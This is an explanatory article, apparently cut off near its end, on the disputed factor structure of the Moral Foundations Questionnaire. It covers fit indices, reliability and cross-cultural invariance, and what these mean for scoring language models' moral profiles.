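# The disputed factor structure of moral questionnaires and what it means for measuring language models' values

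## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and how factor analysis tests it

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a survey that psychologists use to measure how much weight a person gives to different moral concerns, such as harm to the weak, loyalty to a group or respect for authority. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) count hundreds of studies that have used it, across dozens of cultures. AI researchers have also given it to language models since at least 2023, including in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

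Researchers usually give the model each item as a prompt, collect a number on the questionnaire's scale, average the numbers into five scores (six with the 2023 revision, the MFQ-2), and report the scores as the model's moral profile. It is easy to read the profile politically, because American liberals and conservatives tend to answer the questionnaire differently. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) conditions models on moral values from the MFQ and two other instruments, has them respond to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, and treats the shift in their position as a sign of their latent political tendencies.

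Researchers who average six answers into a loyalty score assume that the six items measure the same thing, and that it differs from what the authority items measure. Psychologists test such assumptions with factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that looks for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations among many answers. Results for the MFQ have been poor often enough that the assumption is in dispute.

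### A theory older than its questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitions, none of which reduces to the others. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out the first version in 2004, when most of the field thought otherwise. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, took morality to be justice, and saw group loyalty and respect for authority as a stage that children should outgrow. Carol Gilligan argued that care was a separate ethic. Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare, which covered both justice and care but little else. Richard Shweder, who did his research in Bhubaneswar, India, thought that these accounts described the morality of secular Western societies, and that people elsewhere also talked about morality in terms of duty and community, and of sanctity and sin.

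*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) uses an analogy with taste to explain what Haidt and Joseph were looking for. The tongue has five kinds of taste receptor, and every cuisine, however local, has to please it. Moralities might likewise vary enormously and still appeal to the same few innate sensitivities. To find candidates for these sensitivities, Haidt and Joseph compared lists of virtues from many cultures with work on human and primate evolution. They kept a concern if it was widespread and if someone had already published a plausible account of how it evolved. The five that met both criteria were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

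Researchers on values had usually started from data. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) point out in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* that earlier researchers such as Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach measured a large number of values and used factor analysis to reduce them to a smaller set. Haidt and Joseph started from the theory instead. Since nobody derived the number five from survey answers, a factor analysis of the questionnaire is a real test of it, and the answers might have fallen into two groups or seven.

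A bad result for the five-factor model, however, does more damage to the questionnaire, and to any profile based on it, than to the theory. In the 2013 chapter, Graham and colleagues rest the theory on four claims: the moral mind has an innate first draft, culture edits that draft, intuition comes before reasoning, and morality is plural. They would give up the theory if any of these proved false. The list of five foundations is not one of the four claims, and they expect it to change. They think there are more than five and mention liberty as a candidate.

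The 2009 article also sorts the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals and their rights. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups and roles. Graham and colleagues proposed that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. They warned against equating the two groups with left and right in every society, because socialists have often put the group above the individual, and libertarians on the right put the individual above the group.

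### Items and scoring

The original version, the MFQ-30, has 30 scored items. The self-scoring form by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, opens with 15 relevance items. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The form then has 15 judgment items, which are moral statements that respondents rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has six items, three of each kind.

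| Foundation | Ancestral problem behind it, according to the theory | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | "Whether or not someone was cruel" (relevance) |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" (relevance) |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | "I am proud of my country's history" (judgment) |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" (judgment) |
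| Purity | Avoiding communicable disease | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" (judgment) |

Two more items identify respondents who are not reading the questions. One asks how relevant it is that someone was good at math, and the other asks whether it is better to do good than to do bad. Neither counts toward a score.

The score for each foundation is the sum of its six items. If a respondent gives the three care items in the relevance half 5, 4 and 5, and the three in the judgment half 4, 3 and 2, the care total is 23 out of 30, and the mean is about 3.8. For comparison, the form lists the average totals of politically moderate Americans: 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Other studies report means, and some change the scale. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used a Polish version with answers from 1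 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, which alone raises every mean by a point.

The total doesn't show which answers produced it. The 2 in this example might be a response to the item stating that killing a human being can never be right, which a compassionate person who believes in self-defence could well reject. A strict pacifist who is less moved by other people's distress could also score 23.

The two halves also ask for different kinds of answers. Graham and colleagues described relevance ratings as "self-theories" because they record what people believe influences their moral judgments, which may differ from what actually does. Judgment items ask people to make moral judgments, and a few come close to political opinion, such as the item on whether it is wrong that rich children inherit money and poor children inherit nothing. The difference in format can itself produce correlations. Someone who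 rates nearly every consideration as very relevant will raise all five of their scores, whatever their views on loyalty or purity. Psychologists call such shared variation a method factor. Because the MFQ-30 covers every foundation in both formats, an analyst can estimate and separate out this variation, but Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, knew of only one earlier analysis that had done so.

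### From correlated answers to factors

Suppose a thousand people answer the care items, and those who find cruelty highly relevant also tend to agree that compassion is the most crucial virtue. One explanation is that people differ in some general concern for suffering, and that this concern pushes both answers up or down together. Factor analysis writes the idea as an equation for each item:

x = λf + e

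Here x is a person's answer minus the average answer to that item, f is the person's level on the unobserved factor, and the loading λ is how strongly the item depends on the factor. The error e covers everything else that affects the answer, including moods, misreadings and whatever is peculiar to the item. *Thinking thrice about sum scores* (Widaman and Revelle, 2022) uses the raw answer instead, which adds an intercept ν and gives x = ν + λf + e. The intercept is the expected answer from someone at the average level of the factor, and it matters when comparing groups.

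The equation can be tested because it implies how strongly the items should correlate. If all items and the factor have variance 1, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of .8 and .5 should correlate at .40, and a third item with a loading of .6 should correlate with them at .48 and .30. With six items, six loadings have to reproduce 15 correlations. If no set of loadings comes close, a single factor does not explain the correlations.

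With several factors, the correlation between two items on different factors is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the factors, φ. If all loadings are .7 and φ is .5, two loyalty items correlate at .49, and a loyalty item correlates with an authority item at about .25. As φ approaches 1, these two correlations converge, and one factor fits the data about as well as two. The 30 items of the MFQ-30 have 435 correlations among them. The five-factor model, in which each item loads only on its own foundation, approximates these with 30 loadings and 10 correlations between factors.

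Researchers can derive the pattern of loadings from the data or specify it beforehand. In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor, and the analyst looks at which items group together and then names the groups. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of an intelligence test, lists as one of the method's drawbacks that this naming is open to argument. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst uses theory to decide which items load on which factors and sets the other loadings to zero. This is a stricter test. For example, the scoring grid assigns an item about what God would approve of to purity, so if respondents treat it partly as a matter of authority, the confirmatory model fits less well. According to Atari and colleagues, the developers of the MFQ-30 used both methods.

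Models of the MFQ also differ in how they treat the correlations among the five foundations. A correlated-factors model allows these correlations but doesn't explain them. A hierarchical model explains them with broader factors, usually an individualizing factor over care and fairness and a binding factor over loyalty, authority and purity. A broad factor then affects an item only through the item's foundation, as *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* describes for school mathematics. In a bifactor model, the broad factor affects the items directly. Each item loads on a general factor and on a narrower group factor. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* recommends a version in which all these factors are uncorrelated, as easier to interpret. In the MFQ, the general factor could be a broad moral seriousness or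 acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Either way, the bifactor model shows how much of the loyalty items' shared variation remains for the loyalty factor once the general factor is accounted for.

None of these models proves that a hidden variable causes people's answers, though researchers often read them that way. *Network models of driver behavior* describes this causal reading as the one most in line with practice in its field. But attitudes may also influence each other. Someone who comes to value loyalty to family might grow more respectful of parents, without a common source behind both. Network models, which *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* reviews for psychiatric symptoms, assume this kind of mutual influence. For yes-or-no items, *Three representations of the Ising model* shows that common causes, mutual influence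 and selection on a common effect can account for the same associations equally well. The proof does not cover the MFQ's six-point scales, but the same caution applies to them.

### Measures of fit

No model with so few free parameters reproduces all 435 correlations exactly, so analysts measure how close it comes. They start with chi-square (χ²), which grows with the gap between the covariances in the data and those the model implies. They compare it with the model's degrees of freedom (df), the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. The five-factor model of 30 items has 395 degrees of freedom. Chi-square also grows with sample size, and Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, notes that it is almost always statistically significant with 400 or more cases. Researchers therefore use indices that rescale it.

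The comparative fit index (CFI) places the model between perfect fit and a null model in which no item correlates with any other. With d = χ² − df,

CFI = (d of the null model − d of the proposed model) / d of the null model

A value of 1 is the best possible. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses misfit per degree of freedom in a sample of N people:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

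Here zero is best. By common convention CFI should be at least .95 and RMSEA at most .06.

CFI and RMSEA can disagree. In an invented example, 2,001 people answer the 30 items. The null model has a χ² of 10,435 on 435 degrees of freedom, so its d is 10,000. The five-factor model has a χ² of 2,195 on 395 degrees of freedom, so its d is 1,800. CFI is then (10,000 − 1,800)/10,000, or .82, which clearly fails. RMSEA is the square root of 1,800/(395 × 2,000), or .048, which passes. Zakharin and Bates cite similar values for the real questionnaire, a CFI of .824 and an RMSEA of .046, from the validation study its developers published in 2011.

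Which index deserves more trust depends partly on how strongly the items correlate. When correlations are low, even the null model fits fairly well, so a better model has little room to improve on it. Kenny advises against computing CFI when the null model's RMSEA is under .158, because the result will be too low. In the invented example, the null model's RMSEA is about .107, so a low CFI is weaker evidence against the five factors than it appears. But items that hardly correlate are poor candidates for adding into a subscale score, so this argument supports the factor model more than it supports the subscales.

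The cut-offs are also only rough guides. Some methodologists accept an RMSEA of up to .08 as mediocre and call a model poor only above .10. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Use of Fixed Cutoff Points* (2008), a simulation study, found little support for using .05 or any other value as a universal cut-off. A model can also fit well without being valid. Kenny notes that this can happen even when none of the model's estimates differs significantly from zero.

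### Internal consistency

Many studies that use a questionnaire never test its factor model and report only a reliability coefficient. The most common is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the items of a scale vary together. For p items,

α = p/(p − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When the items move together, the variance of the total score exceeds the sum of the items' variances, and alpha rises toward 1. The usual minimum is .70. Atari and colleagues report that the MFQ-30 subscales fail to reach it, especially in more diverse or representative samples. In the Polish study, alpha was .61 for care and .56 for fairness. With only the three relevance items per foundation, alpha in the 2009 article ranged from .39 for authority to .70 for purity.

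Coefficient omega starts from the loadings. Writing θ for the error variance of an item,

ω = (sum of the loadings)² / [(sum of the loadings)² + sum of the θ]

Six items with variance 1 and loadings of .5 have error variances of .75 each, so omega is 9/(9 + 4.5), or .67. Alpha is also .67 here because the loadings are equal. Widaman and Revelle recommend omega when loadings differ.

An acceptable alpha does not show that a scale measures one thing. Take six items with variance 1 that form two unrelated clusters of three, with correlations of .70 inside each cluster and zero between the clusters. The total has a variance of 14.4, and alpha is 1.2 × (1 − 6/14.4), which is .70. Six items that all correlate with each other at .28 also have an alpha of .70, so alpha cannot distinguish the two cases. Omega in the form above does not show that a scale measures one thing either, because it assumes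 a single factor. Every MFQ-30 subscale consists of three relevance items and three judgment items, so its items could plausibly cluster by type.

### Comparing one group with another

Comparisons between groups require measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the factor in the same way in each group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* (Cintron, Matthay and McCoach, 2023) distinguishes three levels, each of which includes the one before it. Configural invariance requires the same number of factors in every group, with the same items on each. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit increase in the factor changes the expected answer to an item by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare how the factor relates to other variables, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across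 countries* explains, but they cannot yet compare the groups' averages on the factor. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts, so that people at the same level of the factor give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

The item about pride in one's country's history can lower a loyalty score for reasons unrelated to loyalty. If two people are equally loyal but one comes from a country that teaches its past as a source of shame, that person's loyalty total will be lower. A language model has no country. If it answers 0 for that reason, where an otherwise similar person would answer 3, its loyalty total will be three points lower. Anyone who compares the model's profile with the averages for moderate Americans is likely to mistake that gap for a difference in values.

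### The assumptions in a subscale score

Researchers who interpret a subscale score assume that its items share one factor, distinct from the factors behind the other scores. If the six loyalty items split into attachment to family and attachment to country, the loyalty score mixes two attitudes in proportions that depend on how many items measure each one. If the loyalty and authority factors correlate at nearly 1, the two scores measure almost the same thing, and any gap between them is mostly due to noise and item wording.

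Psychometricians disagree about how much more a sum score requires. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf argued that adding up answers commits a researcher to a highly constrained factor model in which all items have equal loadings. Widaman and Revelle reject this, and add that totals make studies easier to compare if everyone computes them in the same way. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (2024) goes further, treating the one-factor model as only one of many sufficient conditions for using a sum score. But the broad class of models it offers as justification still has essentially one dimension, and Widaman and Revelle grant that a single score may misrepresent a scale whose items need two or more factors. The dispute is mainly about equal weights, and these defences of sum scores do little to justify adding up items that do not share a dimension.

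Factor loadings are estimated from how answers vary together across many respondents, so they can't be estimated from one language model's answers to one questionnaire. A researcher who averages those answers into five scores is using a factor model borrowed from human data. The resulting profile depends on that factor model holding both for people and for the language model.

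## Factor analyses of the original questionnaire in human samples

In 2011 the developers of the MFQ-30 published a validation study of 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries, who had filled in the questionnaire online. They fitted models with one to six factors, along with a hierarchical model. The model with five correlated factors fit best, and researchers who report five scores still rely on that result.

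However, the five-factor model was only the best of several poor candidates. Zakharin and Bates report CFIs from .811 in Western Europe to .876 in Eastern Europe, with .824 for the 26,014 Americans, all well short of the .95 cutoff. RMSEA ranged from .039 to .048, which was acceptable in every region. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, add that five factors improved on the simpler models only marginally, and that the developers' own exploratory analysis pointed to two factors.

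Later studies mostly had worse results. This is a selection from the list that Zakharin and Bates compiled:

| Sample and year of study | N | Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean students, 2012 | 478 | Five factors | .681 | .068 |
| New Zealand national sample, 2014 | 3,994 | Five factors | .829 | .063 |
| Swedish students, 2015 | 540 | Five factors | .679 | .072 |
| Finnish national sample, 2017 | 874 | Five factors | .749 | .078 |
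| Hungarian students, 2017 | 403 | Five factors | .681 | .091 |
| US students, 2018 | 204 | Hierarchical | .658 | .078 |
| Three Turkish samples, 2019 | 1,432 | Five factors | .850 | .104 |
| UK online sample, 2019 | 1,042 | Five factors plus two method factors | .910 | .050 |
| Western countries, relevance items only, 2019 | 4,971 | Five factors | .940 | .050 |
| Two Chinese samples, relevance items only, 2019 | 761 | Five factors | .930 | .080 |

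The New Zealand study, by Davies, Sibley and Liu, repeated the developers' tests on a national probability sample. The five-factor model again fit better than models with more or fewer factors, but its CFI was again too low. In every row where the plain five-factor model covers all 30 items, RMSEA is above .06, so the developers' good RMSEA values were not replicated. The three rows with a CFI above .90 are for models that either add method factors or leave out half the questionnaire.

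### Models with fewer factors

*Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a Dutch study of a 20-item short form, lists three simpler models that have a basis in theory. The first has a single morality factor, the second has an individualizing factor and a binding factor, and the third has one factor for each of what Shweder called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity.

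Curry and colleagues write that researchers typically fall back on a two-factor model because the five-factor model fits so poorly. Moreira, de Souza and Guerra, in *Validity Evidence of a Brazilian Version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, found two factors among 341 adults and confirmed them in a second sample with fewer items. When all 30 items are kept, though, two factors fit slightly worse than five. In the British sample of 2,039 people that Zakharin and Bates analysed, CFI was .699 for two factors and .724 for five, with RMSEAs of .076 and .074. The five foundations therefore capture a little structure that the two broad factors miss.

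Curry and colleagues propose a rival theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that neither care nor purity will form a factor of its own, so they had a stake in the outcome. But they ran exploratory analyses, which were a fair test of whether the five foundations would appear. They analysed the relevance and judgment items separately and used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than factors extracted from random numbers.

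Among 1,042 British respondents, the relevance half gave three factors: care with fairness, loyalty with authority, and a single item about disgust. The judgment half did give five, but they were care with fairness, purity, patriotic authority, family, and a single item about gender roles. Among 469 Americans, the relevance half gave two factors, essentially the individualizing and binding groups. The judgment half gave four, one of which combined martial virtue with the item on inherited wealth. Forcing a five-factor solution on the American data did not recover the foundations in either half. Care and fairness stayed together throughout, but the loyalty, authority and purity items grouped differently between halves and between countries.

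Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, added nine items on liberty, the candidate sixth foundation, and analysed answers from 428 British adults. Their parallel analysis suggested five factors, but two had only two or three items each. Harper and Rhodes kept the other three, arguing that a measure should be parsimonious and coherent, and named them traditionalism (mostly loyalty, authority and purity items), compassion (care and fairness items) and liberty (the new items).

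In a second sample of 322 people, the three-factor model at first had a CFI of only .77. Harper and Rhodes then dropped the worst-fitting items, leaving 18, and the CFI rose to .87. The original five-factor model had a CFI of .73 in the same sample. The gap between .87 and .73 overstates the three-factor model's advantage, because the two figures come from different sets of items and Harper and Rhodes used this sample to choose which items to drop.

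The correlations between the ordinary foundation scores in that sample are better evidence that there are fewer than five dimensions. Loyalty and authority correlated at .73, and care and fairness at .59. Measurement error pulls such figures down. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With alphas of .74 for loyalty and .79 for authority, this gives

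.73 / √(.74 × .79) = .95

The corrected correlation is .93 for care and fairness but only .26 for care and authority. By this estimate, loyalty and authority scores measure almost the same thing, as do care and fairness scores. The correction is rough, since alpha is an imperfect measure of reliability and shared response habits can inflate the correlations. However, such inflation would also raise the correlation between care and authority, which stayed low.

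Applied researchers often see such results and report five scores anyway. *Moral Foundations and Obesity*, which used a Spanish translation, ran an exploratory analysis and found seven factors with eigenvalues above one, meaning that each accounted for more variance than a single item. A forced five-factor solution explained 52.1% of the variance. The study then used the usual five scores and averaged them into individualizing and binding composites. Its care and fairness scores correlated at .66, or .95 after the same correction.

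### Relevance and judgment as method factors

One of the two factors that Harper and Rhodes discarded suggests that question format is another source of misfit. Its three items are about compassion for those who suffer, killing, and laws that treat everyone fairly. Two are care items and one is a fairness item, so their content fits the compassion factor. But all three are judgment items, while the five items that remained on the final compassion factor are all relevance items. Harper and Rhodes may therefore have separated two question formats more than two moral concerns.

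An analyst can estimate the effect of format by giving each item a second loading:

x = λf + κm + e

As before, f is the foundation, and m is a method factor shared by all 15 items of the same format, with its own loading κ. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod model. Curry and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: the plain five-factor model, a hierarchical model, and a ten-factor model in which relevance and judgment items measure separate but related versions of each foundation. The plain and hierarchical models failed in both countries. In the United States, only the model with method factors was adequate on every index.

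The British version of that model had a CFI of .910. Curry and colleagues counted anything above .90 as acceptable, whereas Zakharin and Bates expect .95 and so treat .910 as a failure. Curry and colleagues still rejected the five foundations, partly because they had not found them in their exploratory analyses. Their new questionnaire, which copied the MFQ's two formats, also fit badly until they allowed for format, so the problem is not limited to the MFQ's items.

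Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with five samples and 464,229 respondents. Their model, which they call a bifactor model, also accounts for the two kinds of items alongside the five foundations. It greatly improved fit and changed the strength of the correlations between the foundations and various attitudes, cognitive styles and moral decisions. A conference poster by Wormley, Grimm and colleagues (2022), *You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference*, reports that political attitudes were among the outcomes affected. Its co-authors include Mohammad Atari, who led the questionnaire's 2023 revision.

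These analyses are the most favorable evidence for the five foundations in this literature, since much of the misfit appears to come from the format of the questions. Wormley and colleagues leave open whether the format factors, relevance and judgment, reflect something substantive, such as how much people think about morality in general terms, or only habits of using a rating scale.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using only one half of the questionnaire. CFI is then much higher, as the last two rows of the table show, but the method factor is still present and can't be detected without items in another format. Wormley and colleagues recommend keeping both halves and modelling the difference between them. Ordinary foundation scores are calculated from both halves without this modelling, so they include the effects of each format.

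### A model with thirteen factors

Zakharin and Bates started from the model with method factors and added to it until it fit. They had 2,039 usable respondents, mostly students at the University of Edinburgh and people from the surrounding community. They built the model on a randomly chosen half of these respondents and checked it on the other half. Then they fitted every version to four existing datasets, including one from 452 students at two Chinese universities.

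The table below shows the model's fit at each stage as it grew. Besides CFI, it gives the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), a similar index that has the same usual cut-off of .95 but penalizes extra parameters more heavily. Kenny prefers TLI because he considers the penalty in CFI too low.

| Model | Free parameters | UK training half: CFI | UK training half: TLI | Chinese students: CFI | Chinese students: TLI |
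|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 100 | .724 (full sample) | .696 (full sample) | .607 | .567 |
| Adding two method factors | 130 | .843 | .813 | .794 | .754 |
| Adding binding and individualizing factors | 161 | .901 | .871 | .835 | .785 |
| Adding two more foundations | 172 | .918 | .890 | .871 | .826 |
| Adding a left-right "tilt" factor | 202 | .950 | .926 | .911 | .868 |
| Adding a general factor | 232 | .963 | .939 | .932 | .887 |

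The binding and individualizing factors affect the items directly, as in a bifactor model, because earlier hierarchical models had not improved the fit. Zakharin and Bates then looked at which items still correlated more than the model allowed. Two groups stood out, and each became a new foundation:

- Sanctity took the items on chastity and on acting as God would approve from purity, and the item on men's and women's different roles from authority. The four remaining purity items are about disgusting, indecent or unnatural acts.
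- Loyalty to country took the items on love for one's country and pride in its history from loyalty, and the item on a soldier's duty to obey from authority. The four remaining loyalty items, about family, group and team, became loyalty to clan.

Authority kept four items, on respect, tradition and disorder, and Zakharin and Bates renamed it hierarchy. Care and fairness each kept all six items. Zakharin and Bates present this as support for the theory, but the steps they report only add factors. They never test merging care and fairness, which the exploratory analyses by Curry and colleagues and by Harper and Rhodes would suggest.

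Items could load positively or negatively on the tilt factor. Care and fairness items loaded positively, while authority and purity items loaded negatively. The strongest loadings were -.54 for the item on teaching children respect for authority, and -.53 for the items on gender roles and pride in the country's history. The item on inherited wealth loaded at .35. Zakharin and Bates used the wording of the items to interpret the factor as a dimension from liberal egalitarianism to conservatism. They say it might instead reflect social dominance (a preference for hierarchy between groups) or a wish to give socially desirable answers. Their data could not show which interpretation was correct.

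The last factor had to load positively on every item. It could reflect either the general strength of a person's moral concern or acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. Because the MFQ-30 has no reverse-scored items, someone who agrees with everything gets the same high scores as someone who cares deeply about everything, and factor analysis of the answers alone cannot distinguish the two.

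In the full British sample, the final model had a CFI of .964, a TLI of .941 and an RMSEA of .032. CFI was .956 in the holdout half, between .964 and .971 in the three mostly Western datasets, and .932 in the Chinese dataset, where TLI was .887. Zakharin and Bates call this the first well-fitting model of the questionnaire, but it met their own criteria (a TLI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06) in only one dataset, the 7,130 visitors to the developers' website, where TLI was .951.

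The final model uses 232 free parameters to reach such a good CFI. Of these, 30 are item means and 30 are error variances. The other 172 are loadings and correlations between factors, used to explain 435 correlations among the items. The five-factor model uses 40 for the same purpose. Every item now loads on five factors: a foundation, a format, binding or individualizing, tilt, and the general factor. The model has 13 unobserved variables for 30 questions.

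The model also held up in the holdout half, which it would not have done if it had merely fitted noise in the training half. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each added parameter, fell at every step. But some steps improved the fit much more than others. In the full British sample, adding method factors reduced χ² by 1,849 for 30 loadings, or about 62 per loading, which would be roughly 31 in a sample half that size. In the training half, the two new foundations reduced χ² by about 13 per added parameter, the tilt factor by 9 and the general factor by 4. A useless parameter would reduce it by about 1. The question format was therefore the largest omission from the five-factor model, and the evidence for the later factors is weaker.

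The replications are also weaker than they look. Zakharin and Bates kept the pattern of which items load on which factors, but estimated the loadings afresh in each dataset, and they note that the estimates differed between samples. They also stress that the models ranked in the same order everywhere. That order was mostly guaranteed, because most steps from one model to the next only add parameters, and χ² cannot rise when a model gains parameters and loses none. Most of the outside samples are also too small by one guideline that Kenny cites, which is five respondents per free parameter, or 1,160 people here. Of the four outside datasets, only the one from the developers' website is that large, and the Chinese one has fewer than two respondents per parameter.

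Good fit does not single out one structure either. The researchers who collected the Finnish sample fitted nine factors, splitting purity into three, and reached a CFI of .866 and an RMSEA of .059. With this many factors available, other arrangements might fit as well as the one Zakharin and Bates chose. Their structure reproduces the correlations, but showing that it is the structure of people's moral concerns would take much more evidence. They did not test whether scores on the seven foundations predict anything better than scores on the usual five, and leave this to future work.

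Two other teams, each with its own method, also found that attachment to country behaves differently from attachment to family or group, which supports that part of their model. The Finnish researchers separated the items about one's own country from the other loyalty items and grouped them with an item from authority. Curry and colleagues found a factor of patriotic authority among the British judgment items.

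### The dispute over CFI

Defenders of the five-factor model respond to its low CFI values by questioning the index. Researchers in New Zealand and Finland both disregarded it, arguing that the items correlate too weakly for the CFI to be suitable, and cited Kenny's threshold of .158 for the null model's RMSEA.

The number .158 comes from an identity that links the indices:

TLI = 1 − (RMSEA of the proposed model)² / (RMSEA of the null model)²

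If the proposed model has an RMSEA of .05 and the null model has one of .158, TLI is .90. If the null model's RMSEA is lower, a proposed model with an RMSEA of .05 has a TLI below .90. CFI follows almost the same pattern, but when it is below 1 it is always slightly higher than TLI.

The British data show how much this matters. In the five-factor test by Zakharin and Bates, χ² was 4,752.32 on 395 degrees of freedom with 2,039 people, and CFI was .724. The model's d, the excess of χ² over its degrees of freedom, is therefore 4,357. Since CFI is .724, this is 27.6% of the null model's d, which must be about 15,790. The null model has 435 degrees of freedom, so its RMSEA is

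√[15,790 / (435 × 2,038)] = .133

This is below Kenny's threshold. To reach a CFI of .95, a five-factor model would have to bring its d down to 5% of 15,790, or about 789, and its RMSEA would then be

√[789 / (395 × 2,038)] = .031

This is about half the conventional limit. A model with an RMSEA of exactly .06 would pass on that index but fail on CFI, which would be about .82. The two conventional cut-offs therefore can't both be reasonable for these data.

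A questionnaire can also have a null RMSEA of .133 without terrible items. Thirty items that all correlated at .30, and fit a single factor perfectly, would have a null RMSEA of about .136. They would have to correlate at about .37 to reach Kenny's threshold of .158. That threshold is high for a long questionnaire on a broad subject, and most of the five-factor samples in the first table also fall short of it by the same calculation.

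So the defence answers one common argument, that the five-factor model must be wrong because its CFI is below .95, but it doesn't show that the model fits. Anyone who sets CFI aside has to rely on RMSEA, which was .074 in the British sample and between .069 and .103 in the other four datasets that Zakharin and Bates used. Three of these five values would count as mediocre by the looser standard, but none meets the usual cutoff of .06.

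The correlations are not always weak. In one of those datasets, from about 550 Americans recruited online in 2018, the reported figures imply a null RMSEA of about .18, comfortably above Kenny's threshold. The five-factor model still had a CFI of only .801 and an RMSEA of .085.

A low baseline also can't explain why other models fit the same answers so much better, because CFI compares every model of a dataset with the same null model. In the full British sample, adding method factors alone raised CFI from .724 to .839 and lowered RMSEA from .074 to .058. Whatever the cut-off, the five-factor model omits a large, identifiable source of covariance among the items.

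The individual scales have problems that do not depend on any fit index. In Curry and colleagues' British sample, alpha for the three fairness judgment items was .28, so the average correlation between them was only about .11. Alpha for the other judgment scales ranged from .47 for care to .68 for purity. The relevance scales were higher, at .60 to .75. When 137 of the Americans answered again a month later, the retest correlation was .80 for the fairness relevance items and .46 for the fairness judgment items, even after a correction for measurement error. The Finnish researchers, who had set CFI aside, still called the fit of the five-factor model rather poor, because most of the judgment items had loadings below .50.

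The item on inherited wealth had the lowest loading of any item in the Finnish sample, .09 on fairness. In Harper and Rhodes's exploratory analysis, it loaded more strongly on traditionalism (-.41) than on compassion (.29). In Zakharin and Bates's analysis it marked the left-right tilt, and in Curry's American sample it grouped with the martial virtues. The item makes up a sixth of the standard fairness score, so a respondent or language model that strongly condemns inherited wealth gains up to five points on fairness for an answer that may reflect politics more than fairness.

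## Comparisons across countries and the revised questionnaire

Moral foundations theory is meant to apply to people everywhere, but most of the samples described so far came from Western countries. If the foundations are innate, the questionnaire should yield the same factors in Kenya or Thailand as in California. Comparing national averages also requires equal loadings and intercepts. The developers' 2011 validation compared Eastern with Western respondents, and the Eastern group scored higher on loyalty and purity. But as Atari and colleagues point out, everyone in that comparison had answered in English on the developers' website.

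### Twenty-seven countries and thirty societies

Two psychologists at the University of Oregon tested the five factors on answers that about 8,000 people gave in 2012 through universities in 27 countries. Each country had between 139 and 411 respondents. They answered a 20-item short form of the MFQ-30, with two relevance items and two judgment items per foundation. The researchers split the countries into three sets of nine so that they could revise the model on one set and check the revision on the next.

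In all nine countries of the first set, including the United States and Germany, the five-factor model estimated at least one correlation between factors above 1, which is impossible. This can happen when items correlate more strongly across foundations than within them. Suppose that loyalty items correlate with each other at .20, that authority items do the same, and that a loyalty item correlates with an authority item at .24. Then φ, the estimated correlation between the two factors, is .24/.20, or 1.2. An estimate above 1 usually means that the data don't separate the two foundations.

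The Oregon researchers then looked for a five-factor model that they could estimate. They standardized the answers within each country, pooled the first nine countries, and rotated the factors to match the developers' published loadings as closely as possible. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended foundation. Only one of the five factors had substantial loadings from both question formats. Another combined six judgment items from the loyalty, authority and purity foundations.

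A model based on this pattern ran in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine. In those six countries, its CFI ranged from .788 in Spain to .951 in Morocco. Across the six together, CFI was .870 when only the pattern of loadings had to match, .819 with equal loadings and .621 with equal intercepts. Even this revised model therefore gave no basis for comparing countries' averages.

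Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*. They analysed a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies and found that the five-factor structure held in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD cultures. They took this as support for at least five distinct moralities.

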